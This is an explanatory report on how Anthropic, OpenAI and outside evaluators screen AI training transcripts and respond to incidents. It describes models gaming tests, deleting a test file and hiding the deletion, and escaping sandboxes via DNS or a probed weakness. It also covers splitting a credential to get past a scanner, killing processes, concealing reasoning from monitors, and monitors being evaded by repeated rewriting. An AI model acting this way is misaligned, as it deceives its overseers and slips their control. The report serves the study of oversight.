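In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. Anthropic began with METR in October. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

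METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in its assessment of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers of the published report therefore have to take much of the argument on trust.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far. Accenture's independence is open to question because, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

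OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Its agreement lets METR sample checkpoints, training and test rollouts, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the model's internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

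Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says they will get reinforcement-learning results, with reasoning and rewards where available, and can query intermediate checkpoints. This is much of what a company's own alignment team would read, but the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

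The evaluators have less freedom to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

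The dispute sharpened after OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI's stated reason was that they had violated its policies on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak, who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, now says OpenAI is quietly retreating from Altman's pledge.

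In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

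## How automated screening selects what people read

Staff and outside evaluators can read only a small share of the rollouts they can access. They usually rely on automated screening to choose which ones to read, in which models or classifiers summarize transcripts or flag some for a person. Anthropic has published the most about this screening. Its main method examines the text of the rollouts, and a newer one uses measurements taken inside the model as it writes.

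### Recursive summarization

In the text-based method, which Anthropic calls recursive summarization, staff take a sample of rollouts and a model writes a short summary of each transcript. The model then goes through these summaries in groups and describes what recurs in each group and what stands out. If there are still too many group summaries for a person to read, the model groups and summarizes those too.

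Researchers can learn the model's common habits from the group summaries and find exceptions through the ratings for surprising behavior, which Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview. They then read the underlying transcripts to check what happened.

An example with invented numbers shows why one round of summaries is not enough. If a model writes 100 words about each of 1.5 million rollouts, it produces 150 million words. Summarizing those summaries in groups of 100, with 100 words per group, reduces the total to 1.5 million words. Repeating that step leaves 150 summaries totaling 15,000 words, which a person can read in about an hour.

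Each round of summarizing also loses information. If the model searches for the answer key in one rollout out of a group of 100, the group's description may cover that in half a sentence, and the next round may drop it. Rating each summary separately helps, because a strange rollout keeps its high score even if the rest of its group is ordinary.

However, the rating cannot reflect anything that the first summary left out. In one rollout, Claude Opus 5 had to estimate how likely a Swift program was to compile. It repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning, then submitted 0.82 without explanation. A summary saying that the model reviewed the code and gave it a score of 0.82 would be accurate but would omit the discrepancy. Anthropic's review did catch this case and some others like it. Most involved estimates or numbers read from a figure.

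Researchers also have to return to the transcripts because counting high ratings alone can make good behavior look like misconduct. In a separate check for sandbagging by Opus 5, Anthropic sampled 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. A model rated each one on a ten-point scale for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness, and 18 scored above 1. In 16 of those, Opus 5 had found a way to get extra points from the grader but decided against using it, for instance because doing so would be gaming the test.

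### The review of Claude Opus 5

The largest review Anthropic has described in detail was for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic used tools built on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, to summarize about 1.5 million rollouts from the final phase of training, across thousands of environments. Staff reviewed the summaries and underlying transcripts. Various Claude models also read about 400 sampled transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims directly.

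So models did most of the full readings too. Experts reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand, but these came from the whole alignment assessment, which also included test conversations. Anthropic also says it automatically screened 15% of its reinforcement-learning transcripts. It does not explain how that share relates to the 1.5 million, so we cannot combine the two figures to estimate the size of the run.

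Besides the overconfident answers described earlier, the review found that Opus 5 often did more than the user had requested, especially in coding, where it added fixes, tests and new files. In every such rollout that a model read in full, Opus 5 told the user about some or all of what it had added. This is reassuring about the usual case, but it is based on at most 400 transcripts.

Some of the rarer findings depend on small details in the reasoning. Opus 5 sometimes submitted a program without running it, in one case after writing "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust." In other cases it blamed a visible defect on the environment and declared the task finished, or treated its memory of how a software library behaves as fact when it had no way to check.

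Claude Mythos 5 had drifted into dense reasoning notation that people could not follow. Anthropic reports that the review found no clear sign of this in Opus 5, and no clear evidence that Opus 5 had unexpected goals of its own. The second result is weaker evidence because a hidden goal might leave no trace in any single summary, while a conspicuous change in notation would be hard to miss across so many.

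### Rates from earlier reviews

The rates given earlier for Mythos Preview came from this kind of review. In every network workaround Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete the task. Prompting the model not to escalate its access did not always work.

Anthropic used the same method on Opus 4.8. The most notable finding was that the model mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than earlier models had, though that comparison is anecdotal. Roughly 0.1% of rollouts contained speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's instructions, for example about what a hidden test would catch, as a basis for choosing an answer, or about whether the task was a trap. This behavior is close to what OpenAI and Apollo call metagaming.

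| Model reviewed | Rollouts summarized | Model behind the tools | Rates published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Several hundred thousand, from much of training | Claude Opus 4.6 | Network workarounds attempted in about 0.05% and successful in about 0.01%; escalated access in about 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several hundred thousand, from much of training | Claude Opus 4.7 | Speculation about graders in about 0.1% |
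| Claude Opus 5 | About 1.5 million, from the final phase | Claude Opus 4.8 | None in the training review |

The rates include only cases that the tools and their users detected. They are too low if the summaries missed cases and too high if mistaken flags were left in.

The table also shows why it is risky to compare one model with the next. Anthropic changed the reading model each time, and for Opus 5 it looked at a different part of training, the final phase. It found very few cases of Opus 5 repeating an identical failed action many times, which earlier models had done. Opus 5 may well have improved, but a habit that a model loses partway through training would also be rarer in a sample from the final phase.

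### Flags from inside the model

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, called activations, which it computes for each token. To interpret them, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activations into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They name each feature after the kind of text that activates it most. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers and used its features to flag transcripts.

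The company began with a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking, unsafe behavior and distress. Software wrote pairs of texts, one that involved a concept and one that didn't, and these pairs showed which features matched the concept. Staff added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

They then took samples from post-training at intervals and recorded each feature's highest value in each transcript. The software flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

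This kind of threshold will flag transcripts even if the model does nothing wrong. If the sample resembled the reference set, each feature would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 transcripts. Many flags also have mundane explanations, since a deception feature may activate when the model reads about deception or writes dialogue for a dishonest character. Claude-based tools therefore grouped the flagged transcripts. Anthropic discarded the groups with such explanations and filtered the rest for notable behavior, and people reviewed only the most concerning groups.

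In one flagged rollout, Mythos Preview had to delete files as part of a code change. A bug in the environment left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, and someone reading a summary might have thought it sensible. But while the model was considering the idea, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic was concerned that training on such a rollout could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

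The label describes the texts on which the feature is usually active, so it does not show that the model felt guilty. The flag still led people to a faulty environment that they would not have found from the outcome alone. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems it found this way, but says it never used the features directly as a training signal.

### What activations can add to the text

Anthropic also uses a tool called an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe in ordinary language the activations at a single token. Anthropic applied it to a rollout in which Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, Python or scripts. Mythos Preview used macros anyway and added an unused variable to its script to declare that it had not. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions of the tokens in that declaration included "compliance marker" and "possibly to cheat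 detection".

In another rollout, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file did not count as modifying it. It then reported that the five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. A careful reader could find all of this in the transcript. The verbalizer also described a hypothetical grader at about 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in its text.

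A verbalizer can invent details in these descriptions, so Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that recurs across many tokens than to any single description. In the rollout with the deleted test, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to rule breaking, but none for awareness of a grader. The company suspects that its autoencoder was too limited to learn such a feature. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader affected the model's actions in either rollout.

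Anthropic used a similar tool differently for Opus 5. An investigator built on Claude received decoded activations for transcripts that other monitoring had flagged. It looked for places where the decoded activations conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or contained something the model had not written. Claude then grouped the findings by theme, and people reviewed the result.

In one of these transcripts, Opus 5 was auditing expenses. A single receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges counted it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model planned to include both charges and note the overlap. The decoded activations at the same tokens included "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt had not mentioned grading. The final report gave the inflated total without the note, and the activations suggest a reason for the omission.

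In another case, a policy blocked Opus 5 from deleting rows in a company's live database, and the model used a workaround without asking the user. Its decoded activations from just before it acted seemed to refer to the user's approval of the deletion, which the user had not given. If this interpretation is right, the model may have wrongly believed it had permission, but someone who read only the text might see open defiance.

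The Opus 5 investigator started from flagged transcripts, so it could explain suspicious behavior but could not find rollouts the other monitors had missed. The feature-based method used on Mythos Preview did not have this limit because it measured activations directly on sampled transcripts. In both projects, much of the analysis used earlier snapshots, so the examples may not represent the finished models.

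### How much the text screen misses

Recall is the share of real cases of a behavior that a screen detects. Anthropic measured it for a key component of the monitoring it used during Mythos Preview's training. The tests included realistic reward hacks and several datasets from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly more broadly. The component reliably detected all of those datasets and about 90% of the reward hacks.

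The 90% figure is the share of hacks detected, not the share of transcripts. A hack counted as detected if the component flagged it often enough that the monitoring would have rated it a severe issue had it appeared in training. The component could miss some of a hack's transcripts and still meet that standard, so the figure doesn't mean that staff would be alerted to nine out of every ten rollouts that contain reward hacking. Anthropic does not say how many hacks it tested, so the precision of the estimate is hard to judge.

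The test did not cover the whole monitoring system, as Anthropic clarified in a correction three days after publishing the report. Other parts of the system might catch some of the missed hacks, but a correct flag might get too little attention at a later stage.

In one missed hack, the model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way. The component described this as inefficient tool use, although it would have been a reward hack if it had worked. The component was also unreliable at detecting when the model did only the part of a task that the grader would check, looked for tasks that offered free points, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. It missed another hack because an inoculation prompt led it to treat the hack as permitted. An inoculation prompt is a training instruction that describes a behavior as allowed so that the model is less likely to learn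 misbehavior in general from it.

Most of these mistakes come from missing context. A reader has to know what the grader checks to notice that a model did only the graded part of a task, and may need the correct answer to notice that a confident answer is wrong. The researcher who built the environment has both, so a team could reduce these mistakes by giving its screening model the grader's code and the reference answers.

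Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite detected hacks to make them less noticeable. The monitoring component held up against a single rewrite but not against repeated revision guided by the component's own reasoning. Anthropic considers repeated revision of this kind unrealistic because it does not train models against this monitoring.

A more basic limit is that the test includes only hacks someone had already thought of, so the 90% does not show how well the monitoring would detect a kind of misconduct that nobody has described yet. The open-ended ratings of surprising behavior are meant to help with that, but their recall is much harder to measure.

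### When a model reads its relatives

In the training reviews of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, one Claude model summarized the work of another. The summarizing model may miss faults that it shares with the model it is checking. Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6* relays a related concern from the forecaster Peter Wildeford. He was concerned that Claude models, including Opus 4.6 itself, had done so much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic had also used the model to debug its evaluation software under time pressure.

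Claude models could plausibly come to share faults through training. Anthropic says that early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. A habit could pass from one generation to the next this way, and a model with the same habit might treat it as normal when screening samples.

Research outside Anthropic gives the worry some support. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The paper did not test whether a model can spot reward hacking in a related model's training transcripts.

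Anthropic's tests offer some evidence against a simple bias toward related models. In SHADE-Arena, an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without being detected by a monitor. Anthropic used a monitor based on Opus 4.6, so if models were lenient toward themselves, Opus 4.6 should have evaded detection easily. It never did so at its maximum reasoning effort, while Mythos Preview evaded detection about 4–5% of the time.

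The monitor caught Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned the side task in its reasoning on nearly every attempt. This shows that a model can catch its own obvious misconduct when its job is to look for it. It is little evidence that a model would catch faults that neither the agent nor the monitor would consider wrong.

Overconfidence is a better test of whether automated readers miss faults they share. The monitoring component failed to catch the same wrong answer that a grader model had accepted in the recall test, so two automated readers let the same unsupported confidence through. People who piloted Opus 4.8 told Anthropic that it, too, was overconfident about facts. Yet when tools built on Opus 4.8 reviewed the training of Opus 5, overconfident answers were the clearest concerning pattern they helped find. An automated reader can therefore sometimes detect a fault it shares. This case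 may have been easier than most, because the reasoning often contradicted the confident answer.

A more direct test would be to have another developer's model screen the same rollouts, then have people read those that only one model flagged. Anthropic's descriptions of its training reviews mention no screening model other than Claude. Using a competitor's model would expose training transcripts to that competitor, unless the developer ran an open model on its own computers. People should also read some transcripts that neither model flagged, since comparing the two models cannot reveal what both miss.

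### Monitoring chains of thought at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes using GPT-4o to check each rollout of a more capable reasoning model for reward hacking while that model trained on coding tasks. For two hacks that had become widespread in training, GPT-4o detected 95% of cases when it had access to the chain of thought and 60% when it had only the model's actions and final output.

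This recall figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 90%, which is a percentage of kinds of hacks. The OpenAI study shows that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one that writes down what it is doing, and how much recall a screen can lose if it leaves out the reasoning.

In a test that Anthropic monitored, Opus 5 calculated 3,300 on a multiple-choice finance question, which was not one of the options, and chose 3,600. It wrote in its reasoning that a detailed breakdown would reveal the inconsistency, then left the relevant figure out of its answer. A screen applied only to the answer would have covered a formula and a result, without the number needed to check them.

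A targeted question also makes results easier to evaluate than a general request for anything surprising, because people can label a set of rollouts for reward hacking and compare their labels with the monitor's. But the monitor may miss behavior it was not asked about. Anthropic's summaries are broader, so a developer could use them to discover a new behavior and then write a specific question to measure it. The OpenAI and Apollo researchers did something similar when they found words such as "watchers" in o3's reasoning by hand and then counted them with software.

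Screens that check the chain of thought rely on text that does not fully record the model's reasoning. However, Anthropic makes the limited claim that when a task requires many steps of reasoning, Mythos Preview does not appear able to hide those steps reliably while still benefiting from writing its reasoning out. Misconduct that requires a long plan should therefore be easier to detect than misconduct that takes little thought, such as leaving a note out of an expense report.

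The OpenAI study also tested penalizing a model for bad intentions that appear in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped stating its intentions where the monitor could read them, so the monitor would have reported fewer cases. Anthropic says it does not directly train its models against its training monitors. There were two exceptions. Some of its supervised fine-tuning data passed through filters that could read earlier models' reasoning, and the error described earlier exposed chains of thought to reward code.

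### Tools that others can use

Teams outside the large labs can use similar methods. Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, helps people analyze collections of transcripts from AI agents. A user describes a behavior in ordinary language, such as "the agent gave up and blamed its tools", and a model searches the transcripts for examples. Docent can also group the results so the user can see whether one fault has several causes.

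The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs. Users write scanners that check each transcript for something specific, either by searching the text for a pattern or by asking a language model a question. Pattern searches take little compute and give the same result every time, so they suit behavior with a fixed form, such as a command that deletes a test file. Asking a model works better for behavior that can be worded in many ways, such as an unsupported claim of success.

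Inspect Scout also lets users compare a scanner's results with examples that people have labeled. Suppose a team reads 200 randomly chosen transcripts and finds false claims of success in 20. If its scanner flags 24 transcripts, including 15 of those 20, its recall is 75% and nine of its flags are wrong. The team can read the five missed cases, rewrite the scanner's question and try again. It should check the new version on transcripts it did not use for the revision, because otherwise it may only have fitted the question to those 20 examples.

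## What happens after a reader notices something odd

A confirmed flag from a scanner, or a strange passage that a reader finds unaided, is a single observation. Before changing anything, a developer's staff need to know whether the model repeats the behavior, how often, and why. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described parts of this process. Outsiders can only guess the other steps from what staff would need to act.

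### From one transcript to a decision

Suppose a reader finds a rollout in which the model was asked to repair a program, but instead turned off the program's error messages and reported success. The reader first saves the transcript with the checkpoint that produced it, the version of the environment and the score. Without the checkpoint, nobody can give the same model the task again. This step is mostly an inference, but OpenAI recommends part of it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company advised developers in September 2026 to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that investigators can rely on them later.

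Staff then run the same checkpoint on the same task many times, because a behavior that doesn't recur in a few tries may still be real. If the model turns off the error messages in 5% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that it won't do so in any of 20 new attempts (0.95²⁰), and staff need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Both companies have used this technique. Anthropic built one of its tests of destructive behavior in Claude Mythos Preview by resampling transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. It is an inference that staff routinely do the same with an odd training rollout.

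The search for other cases is better documented, since the rates in Anthropic's training reviews come from such searches. OpenAI did a similar count in August 2026 after discovering that an unreleased research model was inserting unrelated instructions into its task summaries. It found 27 affected summaries, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. If all the cases come from one environment, the fault is probably there. Otherwise, staff have to look for something the environments share, or at an earlier stage of training.

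Anthropic has said that it considers new training examples a reasonable fix for a simple fault, such as refusing the wrong requests. For a reward hack, it corrects the reward or the environment. With subtler problems, it changes the training only once it is confident that it understands the cause. In one case, Claude models were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff found that two sets of training data on safe behavior were out of balance, which made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style. They showed that the style affected the refusal rate, then corrected the balance without adding any examples of AI safety research. If they had only trained the model to accept safety research requests, it might have kept refusing other harmless prompts in the same style.

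Staff can repair the environment or change the data. They can also stop the run, as OpenAI did in September 2026, or accept the behavior for now. Anthropic has left some behaviors alone for now, including whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative.

It is less clear who makes these decisions. Under a framework that OpenAI announced on September 16, researchers report misalignment incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a stricter rule, from August, for alerts from OpenAI's monitors about likely violations of critical security boundaries. If the responsible teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an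 alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI also separates urgent problems from puzzling ones. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarizes a company post of October 29 about two kinds of automated investigator. Security investigators look for events that may need immediate action, such as a model escaping its sandbox, the isolated system it works in. Alignment investigators look for behavior that deserves research even without immediate danger, and reviewers compare their reports to find recurring patterns. An invented justification like the one Claude Opus 5 gave for its answer to the cube puzzle would be a matter for the alignment investigators. OpenAI has published time targets for security alerts but no deadline for acting on an oddity of that kind.

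### The objection to correcting what readers notice

Some critics of this process fear that it teaches models to look good to readers. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 rollouts, and readers can recognize 80 of those cases. A fix that removes the cause might leave eight cases that readers recognize and two that they don't, while a fix that mostly teaches concealment might leave eight that they recognize and 70 that they don't. Either way, the readers' count falls from 80 to eight, so staff can't tell from the count which fix they have made.

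This can happen quickly if the training software penalizes whatever a monitor flags, as in the OpenAI study where a model continued to cheat but stopped stating its intentions. It can also happen slowly, when staff adjust the training, check a test, and adjust again until the result looks good. The model may then do well on that test but no better elsewhere. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The company acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting a model against an evaluation could have much the same effect as training on the evaluation directly.

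In its reply, Anthropic borrows a standard practice from machine learning, in which researchers divide their data into three parts. They train the model on one part, use a second to choose between versions, and keep the third, the test set, for a final check. Because the test set played no role in building the model, a good result on it is evidence that the model will also do well on new cases.

Anthropic treats its monitoring of training and deployment, along with its alignment audits, as the test set, so it does not train against them or use them to compare possible fixes. When they reveal a problem, staff write a small, fixed evaluation that recreates the problem and test fixes on it. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the test set nor the evaluation. For example, Anthropic addressed blackmail by Claude models with data very different from the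 scenarios in which it tests for blackmail. If the model then behaves better in those scenarios, it has probably learned something more general than how to pass them.

This answers the fast version of the problem well but the slow version only partly. Anthropic concedes that what its monitoring finds still influences training indirectly. If a fix fails, staff will see the same behavior again and try something else, and each round makes the test set a little more like the set they use to choose fixes. This pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, where software scores every rollout, because people make only a limited number of changes. But it can add up over several generations of models, and the monitoring may miss some concealment.

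OpenAI also tries to keep its monitors from influencing the reward. When a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, the company keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged, NDTV Profit reports, so that the model has no incentive to hide misconduct from the monitor. But a successful cheat still gets its reward, so training will continue to encourage it until someone fixes the environment or the grader. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalize attempts to exploit an environment. The two policies are compatible if the grader penalizes what the model did without using the monitor's verdict or the chain of thought. The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning.

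Outsiders may soon be able to check how well this works at OpenAI. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will receive records of training interventions and the behaviors that monitors flagged for the first stage of its assessment there. Apollo could then compare what OpenAI noticed with what it changed in response. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

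### The warning signs in Mythos Preview

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff saw reward hacking that worried them. The company still went ahead with internal use, without knowing how the reward hacking would affect real work. The most concerning incidents then arose in complex internal work, and Anthropic's evaluations had not revealed them.

The company had seen similar reward hacks in earlier training runs, so a rule that blocked internal use after any such finding would have blocked earlier models too. Staff needed to know whether these hacks were worse than usual, and they could not tell from the transcripts.

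Anthropic thinks the main cause was accidental misgeneralization, meaning that the model applied something it had learned in training to situations where doing so caused harm. The company would not expect to see direct evidence of this in the training data. It also says that training may have taught some of the behavior directly, because similar actions sometimes led to successful reward hacks.

How much readers could have done depends on which explanation is right. If environments rewarded the behavior, staff could have followed up the early cases, fixed those environments, and perhaps prevented some incidents. If the model misgeneralized, more reading would have helped less, and the company would have needed tests closer to its employees' real work.

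Anthropic responded by adding the environments described earlier, which penalized reckless actions. It believes a lack of such environments was an important cause of the incidents. It also thinks errors in how it built environments may have contributed, and it is addressing those separately. To avoid Goodharting, staff developed the new environments without repeatedly checking them against any evaluation. They also did not try to copy the internal work where the incidents happened, so Anthropic attributes any improvement in that kind of work to generalization.

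Fewer incidents in later versions could also mean that the model had learned to misbehave in less noticeable ways. The new environments limit this risk because they do not reward the model for finishing the task, but most other environments still do.

### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI had a similar experience with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company had announced in the spring that the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes what happened when employees began to use the model.

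In one internal OpenAI test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their entries.

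In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated the task. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it did this to get past the scanner. Anyone who read the transcript would have understood, but OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

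OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. Staff wrote new evaluations based on the failures they had seen. They also found that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long rollouts, and trained this model to remember them better. They added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it so the user can look more closely.

To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the harm was small partly because the command timed out.

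This test also provides weaker evidence than Anthropic's held-out monitoring is meant to, because staff already knew about these failures when they designed the safeguards. OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat the same action in a rerun, because of randomness and because staff could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. OpenAI has since restored limited access, and it reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after doing so.

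OpenAI does not say who noticed the behavior first. It describes the internal deployment as monitored, but the discovery could have come from an automated alert, an employee's complaint or an engineer reading logs. The GitHub submission was public, so an outsider could have noticed it first.

### The training run that OpenAI stopped

On September 20, a model in training used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to contact an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The model was supposed to have no internet access, but it exploited an error in the DNS configuration. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected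 actions during training* reports. The press accounts agree that the monitor detected the breach before any person did, but they all rely on OpenAI, so they do not independently confirm one another.

An alert like this passes through several automated stages. NDTV Profit reports that in frontier reinforcement learning, a reviewer model checks the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn. If it flags something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the available transcripts. A further stage compares the transcripts with network logs and other system records and decides whether to alert a person. The logs are especially useful for a breach like the one in September, because someone reading only the transcript might not know whether a query had left the sandbox.

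OpenAI stopped the run and then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment. Training resumed on October 1, with the models cut off from the internet. The Insider notes that this was the second such pause in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face.

The September alert came much faster than the response in July. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. This replay has the same weakness as the replay for the long-running model, because OpenAI strengthened the monitoring after it knew about the attack. The September alert is better evidence because it came during a live run.

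Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI published its rules for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration because AI models develop abilities that developers did not predict.

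In its guidelines, OpenAI recommends that both AI agents and people review training datasets, and that a live monitor alert an on-call employee and automatically pause the affected run, The Indian Express reports. Developers should also track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block progress. These thresholds would cover the kind of reasoning that OpenAI and Apollo measured in o3. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company.

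In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identification number. Whenever a job needs model output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a monitoring system sending Control Room a stop request, the job can get no more output from the model. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. Every research job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

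OpenAI has also added reviews between stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) states that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before external release.

### Incidents that came to light late

Some incidents do not reach a person within minutes. When OpenAI announced its disclosure framework in September, it also described six incidents that it had not previously reported. In one, from October 2025, a model being tested on its citations could not find the information it needed. It uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and then tried to cite that file, The Indian Express reports.

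Financial Express lists the dates on which OpenAI discovered the incidents, including May 25, 2026, for a model that uploaded its own data on large lakes when it had to cite a web source. If this is the same incident, about seven months passed before anyone noticed. OpenAI discovered at least two other incidents that day, which suggests that staff found them in a single search of older transcripts.

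In another incident, during the training of the GPT-5.6 series, several instances of the model put instructions into summaries of their own work in order to hide mistakes or misaligned behavior from the user. A reader who relied on the model's final report might have missed the mistakes too.

Outsiders were also the first to publicize another incident. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been writing to it. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Its wording suggests that staff already knew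 about the episode, so they may have noticed it before the researchers did.

### When graders can see the reasoning

If a grader sees the chain of thought during training, the model can learn to leave out its intentions, so people who later read the transcript won't see them. This is why it matters to readers that an error exposed the reasoning to graders in about 8% of Mythos Preview's rollouts.

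The damage depends on what the grader did with the reasoning. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will ignore the reasoning even if it receives it. But Anthropic says the reward code included preference models in some cases. A preference model predicts which answers people would like, and it could well give a lower score to a rollout in which the model being trained admits to taking a shortcut. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it.

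Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two earlier models with the same error, also had a separate error that exposed far fewer rollouts, mostly near the end of training. A thorough search for similar cases at that point might have found the larger error before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

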